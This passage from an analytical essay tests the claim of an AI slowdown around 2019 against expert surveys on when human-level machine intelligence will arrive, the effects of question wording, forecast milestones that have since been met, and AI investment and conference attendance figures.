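| 2019 | 296 authors of machine-learning papers | Doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |

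Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the four surveys of 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts lists 2040 as the median for the leading researchers they surveyed, but that is the median for all four groups combined. Their paper gives 2050 for the leading researchers.

The medians before 2016 fall between 2035 and 2050, and those since then are all 2060 or later. This apparent shift of ten or twenty years doesn't clearly support the BBC's account, because the early surveys mostly reached people who were unusually interested in AGI. People who think a project will succeed are more likely to join it, and those working on it tend to underestimate how long it will take. Müller and Bostrom asked four groups the same question. The median answer was 2040 among people at the AGI conferences and 2048 or 2050 in the other three groups.

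The definition also became harder to meet. In 2012 machines only had to match a typical person in most professions, but in 2016 they had to beat people at every task and do it more cheaply. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, acknowledged that a more demanding definition should produce later dates. The effect can be large. In a 2018 survey by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, researchers saw an even chance that machines could do 90 per cent of human tasks within 25 years and 99 per cent within about 50.

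The fairest comparison in the table is between the leading researchers surveyed in 2013 and the published researchers surveyed in 2016, whose forecasts differ by 11 years. The first group had only 29 people, and the change of definition could explain the whole difference. The table therefore gives little reason to think experts had changed their minds.

### The survey of autumn 2019

A survey can show whether opinion has changed by putting the same question to the same people twice, or at least to similar people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) did both, at an almost ideal time to test the BBC's claim about the mood. The survey team invited all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and a similar conference, ICML. Most respondents replied between 16 September and 13 October 2019. A technical error had left some questions out of some forms, so a few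 people answered a corrected version in March 2020.

Of the 524 people who replied, 296 gave usable forecasts. The respondents were somewhat junior, as a third were doctoral students, compared with a fifth of a sample of people who did not reply.

As a group, the respondents gave human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 5 per cent chance by 2030, 18 per cent by 2040 and 50 per cent by 2060. Zhang and colleagues re-analysed the 2016 answers in the same way and got 7 per cent by 2030, 22 per cent by 2040 and 50 per cent by 2058. A difference at least this large between the two surveys would arise by chance about 60 per cent of the time. The typical researcher did not think HLMI was close in either year, so there was little confidence to lose.

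The words "in the same way" matter. In both surveys, each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve *F*(*t*) to these, showing the probability that HLMI exists within *t* years. The curve belongs to a family called gamma distributions, and two numbers, its shape and its scale, fix it completely. For a group of *n* people, Grace and colleagues averaged the curves:

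*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*.

Zhang and colleagues instead took the median shape and the median scale and used them to draw a single curve. Their method is less sensitive to people with extreme views. If a tenth of respondents are nearly certain that HLMI will arrive within nine years and the rest think this is almost impossible, the average probability is about 10 per cent, although the typical respondent would say almost zero.

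Averaging the 2016 answers gives a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2025, while the medians give the same chance by 2032. The 50 per cent date changes less, from 2058 with the medians to about 2061, or 45 years from 2016, with averaging. The choice of method therefore moves both dates by more than the two years between the surveys. Both methods also assume that HLMI will arrive eventually, so they cannot represent the view that it never will.

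Two other differences between the surveys could hide a small loss of confidence. The new respondents in 2019 were given a definition that was easier to meet, which should have led them to predict an earlier date. They were also more likely to have taken their first degree in Asia (39 per cent of those whose background is known, compared with 33 per cent in 2016). In 2016 Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. The larger Asian share should therefore have made the predicted date perhaps two years earlier. Since the date was no earlier, researchers may have become slightly more sceptical, or they may have paid little attention to the definition.

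### The people who answered twice

Zhang and colleagues also wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016, using the original definition. Among the 49 they could match to their earlier answers, the date for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, which was 57 years away rather than the 46 forecast in 2016. This is the best survey evidence for the BBC's account, but a shift of this size would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it is not statistically significant.

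The shift also depends on how the researchers asked the question. They asked 27 of the 49 how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50 per cent likely. The median answer was 47 years in 2016 and 40 years in 2019, so the predicted date moved slightly earlier, from 2063 to 2059. They asked the other 22 how likely HLMI was within a fixed number of years. The median probability for 40 years fell from 22 per cent in 2016 to 10 per cent in 2019, even though the 40-year period ended three years later in the second survey.

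The whole 14-year shift therefore comes from 22 people. When the two groups are tested separately, the change among these 22 is statistically significant (*p* = 0.03) and the change in the other group is not (*p* = 0.86). A few researchers may well have lost confidence, but the survey does not show that researchers in general had.

Researchers were also no gloomier in 2019 than in 2016 about what HLMI would do. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent in 2016 and 2 per cent in 2019. In both surveys, respondents on average expected the effect on humanity to be between neutral and good.

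### How the wording changes the answer

A consistent person should give matching answers whether asked for the year HLMI will arrive or for the probability that it will arrive by a given year. In practice, people expect HLMI much sooner when asked for a year. In the 2019 survey, asking for a year lowered the natural logarithm of the expected number of years by 0.57. Since e^(−0.57) ≈ 0.57, people asked for a year expected HLMI in about 57 per cent of the time that others did. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 57 per cent shorter, but the reduction is 43 per cent. In an October 2023 survey the gap was wider, with HLMI expected in 17 years when people were asked for a year and 34 when they were asked for a probability.

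Asking for a year may encourage people to assume that the event will happen within a reasonable time. Nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts, so the researchers combine the two.

Asking about jobs instead of tasks changes the forecasts even more. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked most respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked the rest when machines could do so in every occupation. The forecast was 45 years for tasks and 122 for occupations. Yet a job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job.

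In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found gaps of more than 60 years in 2016, 2022 and 2023 and could not explain them. They noted that before answering the question about jobs, people had to consider four particular occupations and name one that machines would take over late. Thinking about difficult cases may make the goal seem more distant. In 2016 respondents expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers in 10 to 13 years, surgeons in 31 to 46 years and AI researchers in 80 to 124 years, depending on where the respondents had studied.

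Such large differences make the exact year almost meaningless as a prediction. Surveys that keep the same wording can still detect a change of opinion, because the distortion should be similar each time.

### Forecasts that events have tested

Researchers also predicted dates for smaller milestones. The predicted dates moved earlier for 13 of the 18 milestones in both the 2016 and 2019 surveys, although Zhang and colleagues had made the wording stricter by requiring that someone had achieved the milestone publicly. In 2016 it only had to be feasible for a leading laboratory within a year. The date for a program to write a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for matching the best students in the Putnam competition, an American university mathematics contest, moved 29 years earlier.

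Researchers who believed that AI had stalled would be unlikely to move so many forecast dates earlier. But each milestone had only about 36 forecasts on average, and the overall change was statistically significant on one test but not on another. The dates also depend on how the forecasts are averaged. Grace and colleagues' original method gives 2049, rather than 2059, as the 2016 survey's date for AI writing a bestseller.

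Enough time has passed to check some of the dates. The 2016 dates in this table are the medians that Grace and colleagues reported. The 2019 dates come from respondents who had to name a year:

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2019 forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | – | July 2019 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2023 | March 2020 |
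| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | 2021 | Not by June 2022 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | 2029 | Not by 2022 |
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine | 2024 | 2029 | About 2021 |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks | 2026 (school) | 2029 (college) | About 2023 |
| Find a serious flaw in widely used software by reading its code | – | 2025 | 2024 or 2025 |
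| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | 2032 | 2025 |

Zhang and colleagues credited Pluribus with achieving the poker milestone and Agent57 with achieving the Atari one. The later entries involve more judgement. In 2021 OpenAI's Codex could write short programs from descriptions. In 2023 Steffen Herbold and colleagues found that teachers gave ChatGPT's essays higher marks than those of secondary-school students, though these were short argumentative essays, not history papers. Google announced in November 2024 that its software had found an exploitable flaw in the database program SQLite, and in May 2025 a security researcher used o3 to find one in Linux. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best student had scored 90. DeepSeek produced this result itself, and the problems had been public for a year.

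In their forecasts, researchers were too optimistic about laundry and Angry Birds, and far too pessimistic about mathematics and writing. They had expected AI to master Angry Birds first. Zhang and colleagues suggested that large laboratories may not have tried the game, since university teams with little computing power had won most of the yearly competitions.

At the start of 2022, researchers' forecasts looked slightly too optimistic, if anything. The 2016 forecasts implied that about four milestones would have been met by then, and two had been. The 2019 forecasts implied between one and two, and one had been met. Only the language models of the following years showed how much researchers had underestimated progress.

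It is harder to judge whether AI has produced a hit song or a bestseller. In November 2025 a song by an AI act called Breaking Rust topped an American chart of country downloads, but topping that chart takes far fewer sales than reaching the national Top 40. No openly AI-written novel seems to have become a *New York Times* bestseller by then.

### When the forecasts moved

AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey in the summer of 2022, in October 2023 and in December 2024, with nearly identical questions. The dates for a 50 per cent chance were:

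| Survey | Machines better at every task | Machines better at every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Researchers' main forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, as one would expect if AI was progressing about as fast as they had predicted. If they had seen no progress, they would still have put HLMI about 45 years away, which would have moved the date to about 2067.

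Other answers from 2022 show some cooling. The forecast date for automating every occupation moved 28 years later. The share of researchers who said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first fell from 67 to 56 per cent. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 15 of 18 milestones had later dates than in 2016, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues had found in 2019. Some of this shift is automatic, because the date for any milestone researchers still considered out of reach has to move later as the years pass. Still, some researchers seem to have become more cautious after 2016, though this is a much smaller change than a general loss of faith in AGI.

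Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the main date moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. A change in who answered probably does not explain the shift, because although the 2023 survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, researchers from the new ones had similar views to the rest. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 people responded, or 15 per cent of those it reached, after being offered $50 each. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to take part.

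In December 2024 the main date moved another five years, to 2042. The results appeared only in September 2026. AI Impacts sent nearly 20,000 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where the survey finds people to invite.

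GPT-3 had appeared two years before the 2022 survey, and researchers already knew that language models improved predictably with more computing. Neither fact had brought the main forecast date forward by more than a year. Researchers as a group changed their forecasts only after a system was widely used, so their steady forecasts in 2019 show what they believed but are poor evidence of what was about to happen.

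### Money and attendance in 2019

An AI winter involves a fall in funding, so spending provides a more direct test than opinions. Stanford University's AI Index for 2019, a yearly collection of statistics, reported that AI start-ups had raised $1.3bn in 2010 and $40.4bn in 2018. That is an average growth rate of

(40.4 / 1.3)^(1/8) − 1 ≈ 54 per cent a year.

By 4 November 2019 they had raised another $37.4bn. At the same pace, the total for the year would be about $44bn, a record but only 10 per cent more than in 2018. The 2021 edition of the index put growth in private investment in 2019 even lower, at 5.7 per cent. It also found that the number of newly funded companies fell in 2018, 2019 and 2020.

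Investors were therefore still putting in as much money as ever, but the amount was no longer growing rapidly, and they were funding fewer new companies. This fits Noel Sharkey's phrase "AI autumn" quite well and is very different from the collapses that began the two earlier AI winters.

Investors also kept funding driverless cars despite missed deadlines. The cars attracted $7.7bn in about a year, more than any other use of AI in the 2019 index. Cruise raised $1.15bn in May 2019 and abandoned its own deadline in July. Also in July, Volkswagen agreed to put $2.6bn in cash and assets into Ford's affiliate Argo AI. Ford and Volkswagen's confidence in Argo proved misplaced, and they closed it in 2022.

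Companies also spent heavily on laboratories that aimed to build AGI. The most visible example was Microsoft's $1bn investment in OpenAI in July 2019. The sum was large for OpenAI but only about 6 per cent of Microsoft's research and development spending that year. OpenAI agreed to use Microsoft's cloud service exclusively, so Microsoft could expect to get much of the money back as payments for computing.

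Microsoft's investment shows that it took OpenAI seriously, but not that it thought AGI was likely. A large possible return can justify investing in something that will probably fail. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, so someone who stood to earn the full amount would break even on average with a 1 per cent chance of success. Microsoft did not publish its own terms, but the same reasoning applies to any investment with such a large possible return.

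DeepMind lost £470m in 2018 and £477m in 2019. In 2019 its owner, Google's parent company Alphabet, also wrote off £1.1bn that it had lent the laboratory. Gary Marcus argued in Wired in August 2019 that DeepMind had relied too heavily on reinforcement learning, and asked what losses on this scale would mean for the field, but Alphabet evidently still thought the work was worth the money.

NeurIPS expected 13,500 people in December 2019, 41 per cent more than a year earlier and about eight times the attendance of 2012. Tickets for 2018 had sold out in less than 12 minutes, so the organisers held a lottery the next year. Attendance depended on venue size as well as interest, but demand clearly exceeded the number of seats. Attendance also lags behind changes in confidence, because someone who started a doctorate at the height of the excitement in 2016 would still have been presenting papers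 in 2019.

### The press

Newspaper coverage is the weakest of these measures. A count in the 2018 AI Index found that the share of AI articles with a positive tone rose from 12 to about 30 per cent in the first half of 2016 and then stayed near there. The count ended before 2019, so the tone may have changed later. In January 2020 the BBC's gloomy article and Jeremy Kahn's report on the race for AGI appeared eight days apart. A reporter could find support for either story, depending on whether they called academics and critics or the companies with the largest budgets.

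By October 2026 the usual story about AI had changed. Portfolio wrote, with a little exaggeration, that not a day had passed in recent weeks without an industry expert warning about its dangers.
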